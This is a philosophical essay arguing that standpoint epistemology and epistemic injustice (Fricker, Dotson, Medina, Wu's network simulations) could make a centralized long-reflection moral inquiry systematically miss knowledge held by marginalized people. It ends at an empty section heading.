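# Standpoint epistemology and epistemic injustice as limits on centralized moral inquiry

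## What is a worldwide moral inquiry, and why might it miss something?

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from extinction, works out what is valuable before making irreversible choices. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord developed the idea, MacAskill in interviews from 2018 and in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and Ord in *The Precipice* (2020). Their proposal is an unusually ambitious version of the old hope that people who reason together for long enough will find out how they ought to live.

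One objection to a single worldwide moral inquiry draws on feminist philosophy and the theory of knowledge. Standpoint theorists hold that people with less power are sometimes better placed to understand certain wrongs, and philosophers of epistemic injustice describe how prejudice and a lack of words for their experiences keep these people's reports from being believed or understood. If both groups are right, the inquiry could run for ten thousand years, in good faith and open to everyone, and still leave out moral knowledge that some participants had from the start.

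### The long reflection

MacAskill starts from the fact that people have been confident in moral views that turned out to be wrong. In an interview quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MichaelA's (2020) collection of early statements of the idea, he gives the example of Aristotle, who was deeply committed to moral questions and far ahead of his time on many of them, but still thought slavery was justified because some people's good lives depended on it. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold beliefs their descendants will find just as abominable. A civilization that spread to other stars would take such beliefs with it. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent defence of the proposal, suggests that settlers a few hundred years ago might have spread slavery across the galaxy, settlers sixty years ago might have spread segregation, and settlers today might spread factory farming.

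Ord makes the reflection the middle phase of a longer plan. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview from around his book's release, he describes a first phase in which humanity brings the risk of its own destruction under control, then a reflection "as long as it needs to be", then the work of carrying out what people have decided. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the proposal, quotes the passage in *The Precipice* that sets the goal of finding "a final answer" to the question of which future is best for humanity. For Ord, this may be the true answer, if moral questions have true answers, or otherwise the one people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If reason cannot settle some disputes, the aim becomes the future that best reconciles the remaining views.

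Estimates of the length range from centuries to millions of years. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes a definition that lists several: "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from Greaves and colleagues, thousands or millions from Dai, and perhaps a million from MacAskill. MacAskill has also said 10,000 years, which he compared to the few minutes a person ought to spend thinking before choosing a career, since humanity may last for billions of years. *For A Deep Reflection*, by contrast, predicts that AI-assisted reflection could at some point achieve more in a few years than unaided humans could in a thousand.

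MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people debating. Ord speaks of a "perspective of humanity", which treats everyone past, present and future as if they formed a single agent making a plan. He also observes that the conversation has already begun, mostly among moral philosophers, authors and public intellectuals. He sees some advantage in this, since people can think quietly while nobody is yet fighting over the outcome. *Reading List Preview* raises a concern about who "we" are. Ord himself compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, in which most people alive at the time had no part. *Reading List Preview* also warns that people who have reflected at great length may lose sympathy for those who still disagree, believing they have not reflected enough.

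MacAskill gives AI a large but limited role. In one of the interviews, he says it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell very capable systems to work out what is right and then do it, even though he has some sympathy for the view that there are moral truths to find. He would have AI systems do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps create new and informative moral experiences, while people keep the judgment about right and wrong. He is open to handing that judgment to AI gradually, maybe over a very long time.

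### What would make the inquiry centralized

A debate among ten billion people need not be centralized. People all over the world argue about morality now, and nobody runs the debate or sets a date for it to end. Moral inquiry becomes centralized when it runs through one forum or procedure whose conclusions guide everyone. It then has a single agenda, so somebody decides which questions are open and when. It also has a single vocabulary, because participants need common terms to compare their contributions. One procedure, such as a vote, a consensus rule, a panel of judges or a drafted summary, combines their views into one binding result. A given version of the long reflection may have only some of these features.

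Ord's "final answer" suggests a binding result, as does MacAskill's hope for a goal that people with different values could all treat as the purpose of civilization. Robin Hanson argues that the waiting period alone would require a central power. In the passages that *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* reproduces, he points out that many small local choices, correlated across people and over time, add up within decades to changes that nobody could realistically reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take enough global coordination to count as "world government". If ending the reflection then required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, and it might never stop. Hanson's argument concerns enforcement more than thought, since a world authority could forbid anyone to leave for other stars and still let many traditions argue in their own terms.

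MacAskill wants something close to that. He says in the interviews that humanity should not commit itself to one moral methodology and should have as little locked in as possible. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, quotes and criticizes passages from *What We Owe the Future* that favour political experimentation, more cultural and political diversity, and free speech. MacAskill even considers international norms to stop any one country from becoming too populous. He concedes that this creates a "lock-in paradox", because people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that any power strong enough to enforce such rules could freeze values by itself. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), a critical essay, quotes MacAskill's wish for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory", and his view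 that removing the risk of lock-in altogether would be better still.

His later work loosens the proposal further. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) treats the long reflection as only one candidate for "viatopia", MacAskill's word for an intermediate state from which a society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after a set period, such as twenty years, unless people reauthorize them. In the interviews, MacAskill also floated an idea that involves almost no central control, which is to divide the universe into ten billion shares, one for each person, and let people trade. He thought the outcome would be pretty good, but he worried that if there is a correct moral answer, many shareholders might miss it.

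So the objection applies more narrowly than the phrase "long reflection" suggests. It is strongest where local experiments and rival traditions eventually feed into one forum that compares them and settles the matter for everyone. MacAskill's list of what a viatopia might include has roughly this kind of item, "structuring collective deliberations so that better arguments and ideas win out over time". Someone has to design that structure, and the design will partly determine which arguments count as better.

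### Whether reflection would make people agree

In the 2018 interview, MacAskill hoped that very well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. He said that if they didn't, he would grow more suspicious of the idea that there is a fact of the matter. By 2025 he expected much less convergence. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even after reflecting with superintelligent help, people would probably still hold very different moral views.

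They first explain why today's agreement is a poor guide to whether people will agree later. People with very different values all want health, wealth and autonomy, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once such goods are abundant, people will turn to what they value for its own sake, and a life designed to maximize pleasure looks very different from one designed to satisfy preferences. People also have strong reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Finally, people have so far done very little moral reflection, and small differences between their views could grow as they do more. Similarly, two walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

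AI advisers would correct factual mistakes and faulty inferences, which lie behind a good deal of moral disagreement. But people could give those advisers different starting points and instructions about how to reflect, much as politicians today pick advisers who already share their outlook. Moorhouse and MacAskill then apply the argument to both main accounts of what morality is. If there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, the correct view may strike most people as alien, and they may avoid learning it or learn it and remain unmoved. If there are no such facts, little would lead different people to the same view, because too many questions stay open: which experiences are best, how to trade one good against another, how much weight to give first intuitions, and how far reflection may take a person from her original views.

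Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would converge. Standpoint theory and epistemic injustice support a different objection, which concerns what the inquiry would leave out even if people did converge. Either could hold without the other, but both bear on the procedure for combining views. If people stay divided, Ord's fallback is the best available reconciliation, which depends on which views entered the forum and how much weight they received. If people do agree, MacAskill's inference from agreement to truth is sound only if they have not all overlooked the same thing.

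### What moral knowledge is

Moral knowledge can be defined as a correct moral belief that someone holds for good reasons. This definition leaves open what makes moral beliefs correct, so saying that an inquiry misses moral knowledge doesn't assume that there are independent moral facts to discover. Moral realists think such facts make moral beliefs correct, while constructivists think a moral claim is correct when people would accept it through a suitable procedure of reasoning.

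Moral realists and constructivists can both say that an inquiry has missed something if it leaves out the experience of someone affected. Suppose the claim is that a family wrongs its live-in housekeeper by keeping her on call at all hours. For a realist, the claim is true or false whatever anyone concludes, and the housekeeper's experience is evidence about it, so an inquiry that omits her experience lacks evidence. For a constructivist, the claim is correct if it would survive a procedure that took proper account of everyone it affects. That procedure has to include her experience, so an inquiry that omits it differs from the procedure that determines the right answer. Only a constructivist who held that the forum's verdict is correct by definition, however the forum reached it, would have to disagree, and Ord's phrase about an *ideal* process of reflection suggests a different view. Even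 on the simplest subjectivism, where "better" just means "preferred", an inquiry can be wrong about what people prefer, and a compromise based on that error will be a bad one.

Moral knowledge in this sense includes much more than general theories. Someone may know that a practice humiliates people, that a person who said yes was afraid to say no, or that everybody is asking the wrong question.

### The argument in four premises

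With these terms in place, the objection runs as follows.

1. Some moral facts are easier to notice from marginalized positions, that is, from places in society with less power, status or credibility in the respects that matter to the question.
2. Whatever enters a forum's conclusions has to pass through filters of credibility, vocabulary, agenda and aggregation, and better-placed people do more to shape these filters.
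3. More time, more people or more intelligence does not by itself remove the filtering.
4. A single forum has no outside rival to expose its errors.

*Conclusion:* a centralized moral inquiry would systematically miss some moral knowledge.

The first premise is limited to "some" facts because it fits facts about how people treat one another better than it fits questions such as whether adding happy people makes the world better. It is also about what is easier to notice, so it allows that a powerful person can notice the same wrong and that many people in marginalized positions never do.

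Suppose the housekeeper brings her complaint to the worldwide forum, where it could be lost at any of four filters. Listeners may discount her word because of who she is (credibility). The forum may have no term for being permanently available to others, so the clerk records her complaint as one about long hours (vocabulary). The session may be about wages, which leaves her complaint off topic (agenda). Or her report may get through but, as one among millions, drop out when someone summarizes the common themes (aggregation). No one has to intend this result. The loss is systematic because better-placed people had more say over whose word counts, which terms exist and what the session is about, so the same kinds of report tend to be lost.

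For the same reason, adding participants may not help. If each of *n* people errs by a shared amount *b* plus some independent error, averaging their judgments shrinks the independent part by a factor of roughly the square root of *n* but leaves *b* unchanged. Cleverer participants, or AI systems that supply arguments, also work with whatever has come through the filters. The third premise is only that extra centuries would not repair the filters by themselves, which leaves open that people might use the time to repair them.

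The fourth premise is that gaps are harder to detect when there is only one inquiry. When several inquiries run independently, a gap in one can show up as a disagreement with another, which gives people a reason to look for it. Participants in a single forum would have to find the gap using the same vocabulary and habits of trust that produced it.

The argument needs all four premises. If marginalized positions give no advantage in noticing wrongs, then biased filters are unfair to the people they exclude, but the inquiry loses little knowledge because others could supply the same reports. If a forum can do without the filters, or run them neutrally, the reports get through. If time or intelligence removes the filtering, the reports are only delayed, and a delay of two centuries matters little in an inquiry that lasts ten thousand years. And if rival inquiries survive outside the forum, as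 MacAskill's wish for diversity and experiment would allow, someone can still point out what the forum has missed before anyone acts on its answer.

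## Do marginalized people know moral facts that others miss?

The objection's first premise is that some moral facts are easier to notice from marginalized positions. The fullest case for it comes from standpoint theory, a family of views about how power affects what people know. The theory's earliest version was about factory workers.

### From factory workers to the margins in general

*Standpoint Theory, in Science* (Wylie and Sismondo 2015) traces the idea to Hegel and Marx, and above all to the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács. Lukács argued in a 1922 essay that the owners of capital tend to accept the social order as natural and just because their own class made it. Workers, he argued, keep running into arbitrary constraints, which puts them in a position to see that the order has a history and could have been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology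 and Philosophy of Science* lists two further Marxist grounds: workers have an interest in finding out whom capitalism serves, and they know production from the inside.

In 1983 the political philosopher Nancy Hartsock applied the argument to women. She thought women could see better than men what people needed, and how male-dominated arrangements failed to provide it, because women did most of the work of raising children and caring for bodies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* reproduces a passage she quoted from a Marilyn French novel, in which a woman washing the toilet that three males use reflects that the job keeps women in touch with necessity.

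Other theorists widened the claim. The sociologist Dorothy Smith asked how the everyday world looks to people who work behind the scenes. Patricia Hill Collins, also a sociologist, wrote about "outsiders within", such as Black women employed in white families' homes, who saw those families up close without belonging to them. The philosopher Sandra Harding turned the claim into a research method. She later added the principle of strong objectivity, that investigators should start from the questions that marginalized lives raise, even when they are studying the powerful.

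Critics objected that women have no single experience in common, and feminist researchers came to agree. Alison Wylie therefore restates the theory cautiously. She argues that systems of inequality affect what people are likely to experience and which resources they have for making sense of it, and that this may give oppressed people an advantage in knowledge. Whether it does, and on which subjects, depends on the case.

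### Three theses, none of them automatic

In *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, Toole (2023) separates three theses that people often conflate. The *situated knowledge thesis* is that a person's social identity and material conditions influence what she experiences and so what she knows. For example, one person approaching a building sees the entrance, while another, in a wheelchair, sees stairs and no ramp. The *inversion thesis* is that people with less power tend to be better placed to know certain things, especially about how that power works. The *achievement thesis* is that people have to work to achieve a standpoint, usually together. One way is consciousness-raising, in which members of a group share experiences to find their common causes. Toole compares this to a doctor's training.

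None of this implies that the oppressed automatically know best. The situated knowledge thesis applies to everyone, including the rich, and doesn't rank anyone. The inversion thesis describes a tendency on some topics, so many individuals will be exceptions. The achievement thesis rules out automatic knowledge, because some people never do the work required. Wylie and Sismondo find it difficult to identify any standpoint theorist who holds the automatic view, though critics often attribute it to such theorists.

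Toole also distinguishes a social location from a standpoint. A woman's social location may let her notice that colleagues treat her badly, but she needs a standpoint to understand how sexism affects the way they receive her testimony or which research questions they consider serious. On Toole's account, being marginalized is necessary but not sufficient for the advantages of location. It is neither necessary nor sufficient for a standpoint, so a man who makes the effort can reach a feminist one.

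Tilton (2024) defends the same conclusion in *That's Above My Paygrade* by comparing two white feminists. Susan Brownmiller's 1975 book was a pioneering study of rape as a means of social control, but it also drew on the myth that Black men are especially likely to rape, as Angela Davis pointed out. Gerda Lerner had already criticized that myth in 1972, including its effects on Black women. Brownmiller's race helps explain her mistake, but it can't have made the mistake unavoidable, since Lerner avoided it. The comparison refutes the claim that members of dominant groups *cannot* understand an oppression they don't experience, but it doesn't show how many of them will.

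### Where an advantage could come from

Toole defines an epistemic advantage as being more likely to be right, through having either more evidence or more skill in reasoning from it. When two friends split a restaurant bill, for example, one may have more evidence because she has read the bill, or reason better because she has drunk less wine. Toole treats either as sufficient, but someone with more evidence may also interpret it in a distorted way, and then it is unclear who is more likely to be right. Standpoint theorists themselves believe that oppression can both give people more evidence and distort how they interpret it.

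The philosopher Lidal Dror argues that the advantage comes mostly from things that usually accompany oppression, rather than from oppression itself, so outsiders could in principle acquire it too. Walter and Mossner (2026) disagree in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*. Their dispute has different implications for each of the four main sources of the advantage that standpoint theorists propose.

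Relevant experience is the most obvious of these. Tilton suggests asking a woman who works in a philosophy department to find out whether it is sexist. Dror grants that the woman has better evidence, but thinks other people can get it by joining picket lines, volunteering, reading testimony or doing systematic research. Dror believes that social scientists and historians are in the best position of all. In Dror's thought experiment, a white activist called Jane knows practically every descriptive fact about anti-Black oppression in the United States, but not how it feels. Dror argues that feeling it would add little to her understanding of how racism works.

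Walter and Mossner reply that some of the facts Jane wants to know depend on feelings. Whether a remark is flirtation or harassment depends partly on how the person addressed experiences it. An outsider can learn a list of typical signs, such as groping and catcalling, but new cases keep coming up, such as a man telling a woman that she has a nice smile and should use it more often, or a senior woman at a team lunch telling a junior colleague that lips like hers would let her get away with anything. They argue that people who have lived with harassment recognize these as parts of one pattern, while outsiders have to add them to the list one at a time. If Black people stopped telling Jane what they know, she could neither work out the missing cases by reasoning nor have the experiences herself.

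This argument gives better support to the claim that Jane depends on testimony than to the claim that there are things she can never know. Even if a remark counts as harassment because of how its target takes it, other people can still find out how she took it. Whether outsiders' lists always fall short depends on how well people classify new cases. Walter and Mossner answer this from theories of emotion and the writer Julia Serano's account of her gender transition, without comparing how well insiders and outsiders actually do. They also accept that marginalized people disagree among themselves about such cases. Still, dependence on testimony is a serious matter for an inquiry that lasts centuries, because a forum that collected testimony once and then left the judging to people like Jane would gradually get worse at recognizing new forms of mistreatment.

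Motive is a second source. Workers have good reason to find out where a firm's money goes, while its owner may prefer not to look into it. The philosopher Charles Mills, whom Tilton quotes, wrote of white people who "needed not to know" about racial injustice. Dror counts motive as contingent too, because outsiders can care enough to investigate. Walter and Mossner agree that Jane may care a great deal, but caring doesn't help when she fails to notice that anything is wrong.

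However, people who want to understand a system often only want to get by in it. The housekeeper who is always on call has good reason to learn which of her employers' moods are dangerous, but less reason to ask whether the arrangement is just, especially if the answer would make the job harder to bear. Wylie and Sismondo note that outsiders who have gained a foothold in an institution can fiercely defend the way it works.

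Less powerful people also have to understand both their own world and that of the people they answer to. Māori people had to learn English to live under colonial rule, while the colonizers could manage without learning Māori. W. E. B. Du Bois described something similar as "double consciousness", the sense of always looking at oneself through other people's eyes. A sympathetic outsider will find this understanding harder to gain than Dror's picket line example suggests. Tilton observes that marginalized people sometimes play up to a stereotype in front of the powerful because it is safer, which gives the powerful a misleading picture of them. The housekeeper's employers, for example, may have lived with her for ten years and seen only how she behaves around employers.

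But knowing both worlds requires contact with both, which the housekeeper has. People confined to a remote settlement may know very little about how the powerful live or make decisions. This source of advantage therefore favours subordinate people who are close to power and helps the most excluded people least.

Finally, people who gain little from a system have less need to believe that it is fair. Tilton uses the term "friction" for the conflict between a stereotype and what members of a marginalized group know about themselves and one another. This conflict gives them evidence that the accepted account is false and a reason to look for a better one. But this is the least dependable of the four sources, because ideology also affects people at the bottom of a hierarchy. Toole holds that until people have gone through consciousness-raising, they tend to interpret even their own mistreatment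 in ways that confirm the prevailing view.

Dror's conclusion is compatible with the premise, since a contingent advantage is still an advantage. It may persist for as long as powerful people give other things priority over reading testimony. But the conclusion makes the objection more dependent on its claim that time won't help by itself. If outsiders can learn what marginalized people know, then people conducting an inquiry with ten thousand years to spare have time to learn it and should do so.

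### What oppression takes away

The same oppression that gives people some kinds of evidence can keep them from getting others. Wylie and Sismondo, drawing on the philosopher Uma Narayan, point out that societies often maintain oppression by denying people literacy, education and information about the system they live under. A farm labourer may know how the foreman cheats when he weighs the crop but have no way to learn that the law forbids it. Dror (2021), in *Oppression, False Consciousness, and Emancipation*, adds that ideology can distort oppressed people's view of their own situation even where they have real advantages over others.

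Oppression can also change what people want. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has fitted it to what her circumstances allow, as Aesop's fox decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Suppose the forum asks the housekeeper whether she would like her evenings to herself, and she answers that she doesn't mind being on call. She may mean it and have good reasons. She may be protecting her job. Or she may have stopped wanting free evenings years ago, because wanting them was painful and changed nothing. The forum would record the same answer in each case. If it judged practices by reported satisfaction, a practice that had led people to stop hoping for more would score better than one under which they still wanted more.

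This doesn't entitle the forum to disregard what she says. Powerful people can easily use the idea that others don't know their own minds to dismiss them. Someone who appeals to adaptive preferences whenever he dislikes an answer is still discounting testimony, though the term makes it sound more respectable. A fairer test is whether her preference lasts once she has information, people to compare experiences with, and a real chance to live differently.

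Consciousness-raising can provide some of that, which is one reason standpoint theorists insist that a standpoint is an achievement. But Toole and Tilton both set aside the question of how to tell who has achieved one. So the forum can't invite only people who have a standpoint and ignore those still in the grip of an ideology. In practice it has to use social position as a rough guide. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a philosophical blog essay, argues that position is an imperfect sign of insight, because of false consciousness and poor schooling, but still a reason to look for evidence among the oppressed.

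### Wu's model of one-sided listening

All four sources connect the advantage with marginalized people's lives. In *Epistemic Advantage on the Margin* (2022), the philosopher Jingyi Wu simulates people who learn from one another's results and finds that an advantage can also arise merely because one group ignores another. The paper is also the first chapter of Wu's dissertation, *Those Who Know Better* (2023).

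Everyone in the model chooses between the same two options, A and B. These could be two drugs, or two explanations of why a company hired a certain candidate. Everyone knows that A succeeds half the time. B is in fact slightly better, but people know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each person starts with a random degree of confidence, between 0 and 1, that B is better. In every round, those whose confidence is above 0.5 try B and the rest use A. They then share their results and revise their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

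Suppose B would succeed 60% of the time if it were better and 40% if it were worse, and someone is 0.7 confident that it is better. If she tries B once and it succeeds, her confidence rises to

(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.78.

A failure would lower it to about 0.61, and three in a row would lower it to about 0.41, so she would go back to A. Three straight failures will happen about 6% of the time even though B is better. Because A succeeds half the time whatever B is like, she learns nothing about B by using A. Once everyone has gone back to A, the group is permanently stuck with the worse option, although each of them reasoned correctly from the evidence.

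This risk explains the Zollman effect, a surprising result Kevin Zollman published in 2007. He found that groups with fewer connections between members find the truth more often, but more slowly. In a closely connected group, everyone sees a run of unlucky results at once and gives up on B. When connections are sparse, some people miss those results and keep testing B, and their later results can correct the others. Wu reports that Rosenstock and colleagues later tried a wider range of settings and found no such effect in a considerable part of that range, though they never found the opposite effect.

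Earlier versions of the model assumed that any two connected people listen to each other. Wu divided the population into a marginalized group, who use everybody's results, and a dominant group, who use only one another's. She varied the population from 3 to 18 people, the marginalized share from one-sixth to two-thirds, the number of tries per round from 1 to 20, and B's success rate from 0.51 to 0.8. She ran 10,000 simulations for each combination. The marginalized group found the truth more often than the dominant group in every combination, and found it faster.

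The marginalized group's lead in accuracy follows from the three ways a run can end. Everyone may become almost certain that B is better, everyone may abandon B, or the groups may split, with the marginalized group convinced that B is better and the dominant group back on A for good. The reverse split can't last, because the marginalized group would keep receiving the dominant group's results with B. So the difference between the two groups' success rates equals the share of runs that end in a split.

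More surprisingly, the marginalized group also found the truth more often than a population in which everybody listened to everybody, except in easy cases that took about three rounds or fewer. This is the Zollman effect again. The dominant group hears less, so it keeps testing B for longer, and marginalized people learn from the extra tests. But the population as a whole reached the truth less often, and more slowly, than it would have if everyone had listened. If a third of 18 people are marginalized, for example, the other 12 learn as though they were alone, and small groups go wrong more often than large ones.

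Wu checked whether marginalized people were doing better only because they heard from more people. In a second version of the model, people had more connections within their own group than outside it. For example, a network might have 18 people, a third of them marginalized, with a 0.8 chance of a connection within a group and a 0.4 chance across groups. A member of either group can then expect to learn from 9.8 people, counting herself. The marginalized group still found the truth more often, but generally took longer. In runs that ended in a split, the marginalized group took roughly two to five times as many rounds to learn the truth as in runs where everyone ended up agreeing on it.

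In a third version, the dominant group discounted the marginalized group's results instead of ignoring them. With a discount of one half, news of a success with B would move someone from 0.7 to about 0.74, instead of 0.78 with full trust. Splits no longer lasted, and the two groups always ended with the same belief, right or wrong. When that belief was right, the marginalized group reached it first.

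A longer inquiry helps only if the dominant group gives outsiders' tests some weight. If it ignores them, a split is permanent, because the group has also stopped testing B itself. If it discounts them but still gives them even a little credence, the gap between the groups closes over time. Members of a forum who undervalue some speakers may therefore catch up with them eventually.

The model applies only where marginalized people have access to the dominant group's evidence. As Zollman points out in his commentary on Wu's *Modeling Injustice in Epistemic Networks*, a group that society shuts out of education may never see what others have discovered. The model also assumes that everyone faces the same reality, so it can't represent differences such as how the police treat different groups. Its result doesn't depend on anything about the marginalized group's lives. Any group gains the advantage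 if it learns from others' evidence while others don't learn from its own, and Wu notes that industrial scientists who read academic papers but keep their own results secret are in this position. She presents this one-sided learning as one possible explanation of the inversion thesis.

### From how oppression works to what is wrong

Much of the knowledge that standpoint theorists attribute to marginalized people concerns social facts, such as whom a rule hurts or why victims don't report a crime. Drawing a moral conclusion from these facts also requires a principle. The housekeeper knows that she would lose her job if she refused a request at midnight, but the conclusion that the family wrongs her also depends on the principle that it is wrong to obtain a person's agreement in that way. If everyone in the forum already accepts that principle, she keeps her full advantage, because the first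 person to know the fact is the first who can recognize the wrong. Her knowledge does less to settle whether the family wrongs her if the forum is divided over the principle, for example over whether an employer may buy unlimited availability at a high enough wage.

In *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, Vanello (2025) argues that experience also helps with moral understanding. A victim of a grave wrong has to fit the event into the story of her life, which is painful. Vanello holds that inflicting this pain is part of what makes the act wrong. By reflecting on the pain, the victim comes to understand something about the wrong itself, which she can then explain to others in general terms. His example is Holocaust survivors. A historian may know far more than a survivor about what caused the Holocaust, but that knowledge could not replace the survivor's testimony.

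For Dror, oppression is wrong mainly because of objective features of how people are treated, such as inequality or the loss of freedom, which anyone can investigate. Vanello's view is closer to Dror's than it looks, since he expressly denies that he is ranking victims above everyone else as knowers. He adds that the depth of a harm can be part of the wrong, and that other people can easily underestimate it. If they do, a forum that weighs harms against benefits would get the balance wrong even if it had all of Dror's objective facts. But pain doesn't prove that anyone has done wrong. Walter and Mossner mention committed white supremacists who feel ridiculed and excluded when others reject their views. Their hurt may be real, but nobody is oppressing them, and it takes moral judgment to tell their complaint from a just one.

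Philosophers also disagree about how far the advantage extends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standpoint theories usually claim it only for politically contested topics connected with a group's own subordination. Walter and Mossner cite work by the philosopher N. Dular that extends it to morality in general. Tilton declines to set limits in advance, because she regards them as an empirical question and thinks ideology can affect people's thinking where nobody expects it.

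Population ethics, which includes the question of whether adding happy people makes the world better, is a hard case for the wider claim. Nobody has experienced being a merely possible person, and it is hard to see why people with little power would have a special motive or a clearer view on this question. Wu's mechanism isn't specific to oppression, so it could in principle produce an advantage on any subject. But her simulated people learn from trials that visibly succeed or fail, and no trial will show whether one more happy life has improved the world.

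Some parts of population ethics do depend on facts that marginalized people may know better. Theorists who compare populations have to judge how good the lives in them are, and sometimes at what point a life stops being worth living. Comfortable people might judge that many poor or disabled people fall below that point, when those people would place their own lives well above it. Adaptive preferences complicate the evidence here too, since people may be content with a hard life because of its real goods or because they have lowered their hopes. Better evidence would change the numbers that theorists put into their comparisons, but it would not settle whether they should care about total or average happiness.

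## How can a forum open to everyone fail to hear some of them?

The knowledge of marginalized people helps a worldwide inquiry only if it reaches the inquiry's conclusions, and it can be lost at any of six stages on the way. Someone sets the agenda, and someone chooses whom to invite. The person who has noticed a wrong then has to speak, and listeners have to believe and understand her. Finally, whoever drafts the summary has to count what she said. The philosopher Miranda Fricker explained how prejudice and missing concepts stop such knowledge from getting through, and other philosophers have described losses that she left out or played down.

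### Fricker's two injustices

In the central form of testimonial injustice, a speaker "receives a credibility deficit owing to identity prejudice in the hearer" (Fricker 2007, *Testimonial Injustice*, a chapter of *Epistemic Injustice*). This means that the hearer trusts her less than the evidence warrants because of a prejudice about a kind of person, such as women or Black people. Fricker is mainly concerned with prejudices that follow someone through work, school, politics and the courts.

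Fricker's best-known example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a young Black man in Alabama in 1935, is on trial for raping a white girl. His lawyer shows that whoever beat the girl led with his left fist, and that Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. On her reading, the jurors sincerely disbelieve Robinson because their prejudice affects how they perceive him as a speaker. People in a moral inquiry could make the same mistake while honestly trying to weigh everyone's evidence.

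People in a forum can fail to hear a speaker without holding any prejudiced beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* recounts Fricker's example of a feminist who believes in equality but still reacts negatively to female political candidates. Stereotyped images can influence her judgment without her noticing.

According to a definition by Fricker that Paciscopi quotes in *Epistemic Injustice and Standpoint Theory*, hermeneutical injustice occurs when "a gap in collective interpretive resources" puts someone at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of her social experiences. The disadvantage is unfair because people like her had too little part in shaping shared concepts. For example, before doctors recognized postnatal depression, women who had it faced suspicion from their husbands, friends and doctors.

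The two injustices make each other worse. In *Epistemic Injustice and The Preservation of Ignorance* (2016), Fricker explains that a group's reports and ideas never enter the common stock of concepts if listeners keep dismissing them, so the group's later reports are harder to understand. José Medina writes in *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities* (2013) that someone struggling for words sounds less credible.

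### Before anyone speaks

Fricker uses the term "pre-emptive" testimonial injustice for a tendency not to ask some groups for information. Almost everyone is asked about something, so an open forum can pass a simple test of inclusion and still have this fault. Its organizers might ask housekeepers about housework but never think to ask them about freedom.

Medina describes a less obvious way to exclude someone, which is to treat her as an informant, who answers questions, but not as an inquirer, who asks questions, proposes explanations and judges other people's answers. Suppose a researcher visits the on-call housekeeper, carefully records how many hours she works and believes everything she says. The housekeeper still has had no chance to say that the forum should be asking whether anyone may buy another person's permanent availability. Medina thinks fair communication requires these roles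 to be reversible, so that an informant can become an inquirer.

Agendas can also contain a dominant group's concepts. Fricker takes an example from Mike and Trevor Phillips's account of growing up in Britain as the children of Caribbean immigrants. White Britons discussed whether to accept or reject the newcomers. The newcomers already thought of themselves as British citizens, so they didn't think their acceptance was up to Britain. A national forum on how far Britain should accept immigrants could have taken evidence from thousands of them and still recorded only answers to what they thought was the wrong question.

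### What speakers leave out

Even when invited, the housekeeper may tell the forum about her hours and keep quiet about the rest. Kristie Dotson introduced the term "testimonial smothering" for this in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011). A speaker smothers her testimony when she limits it to what her audience has shown it can take in. Speakers depend on their hearers, and Dotson faults hearers whose harmful ignorance leaves them unable to do their part.

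Medina discusses an example from Patricia Hill Collins. During the twentieth century, Black women in the United States became outspoken on many subjects but seldom spoke publicly about sexuality or about sexual violence in Black communities. They had the words for it, but they distrusted other audiences and feared strengthening stereotypes of Black men as dangerous and of themselves as promiscuous. Giving them more time to speak would not have removed that risk.

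In *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, Joly Chock and Matheson classify smothering as paternalism because the speaker interferes with her listeners' inquiry for their own good and without asking them. This fits a speaker who wants to spare her listeners a misunderstanding, but it fits Collins's example poorly, since those women were mostly protecting themselves and other Black people.

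A group may also see no point in explaining itself. Fricker cites the writer Alice Walker, whose parents, in the segregated South, taught their children to think of white people's racism as something like the weather. They had made a clear moral judgment and had little reason to expect white listeners to accept it. Fear of reproach can also lead people to silence themselves, so that they sense a conflict in their own beliefs but never spell it out, as *Epistemic Hopelessness and Other Vices of Oppression* (Engelstad, 2025) notes, drawing on the philosopher Alessandra Tanesini. Organizers would be wrong to take either silence for agreement.

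### Being believed

Fricker thinks prejudice more often lowers listeners' trust in a speaker somewhat than makes them reject something plainly believable. The drop matters when it takes their trust below the level at which they would have accepted her claim. So the same prejudice harms a speaker much more when she has only her word than when she has documents and witnesses. People making new moral complaints often have only their word, because nobody has yet been collecting evidence about them.

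Including listeners from the speaker's own group doesn't guarantee a fair hearing. Engelstad cites the psychologist John Jost's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of members of disadvantaged groups, and sometimes more, show an unconscious bias against their own group. Tests of unconscious bias don't measure how people judge testimony, so the figure doesn't show how many housekeepers would disbelieve another housekeeper, but it is a reason not to assume that none would.

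### Missing, refused and distorting concepts

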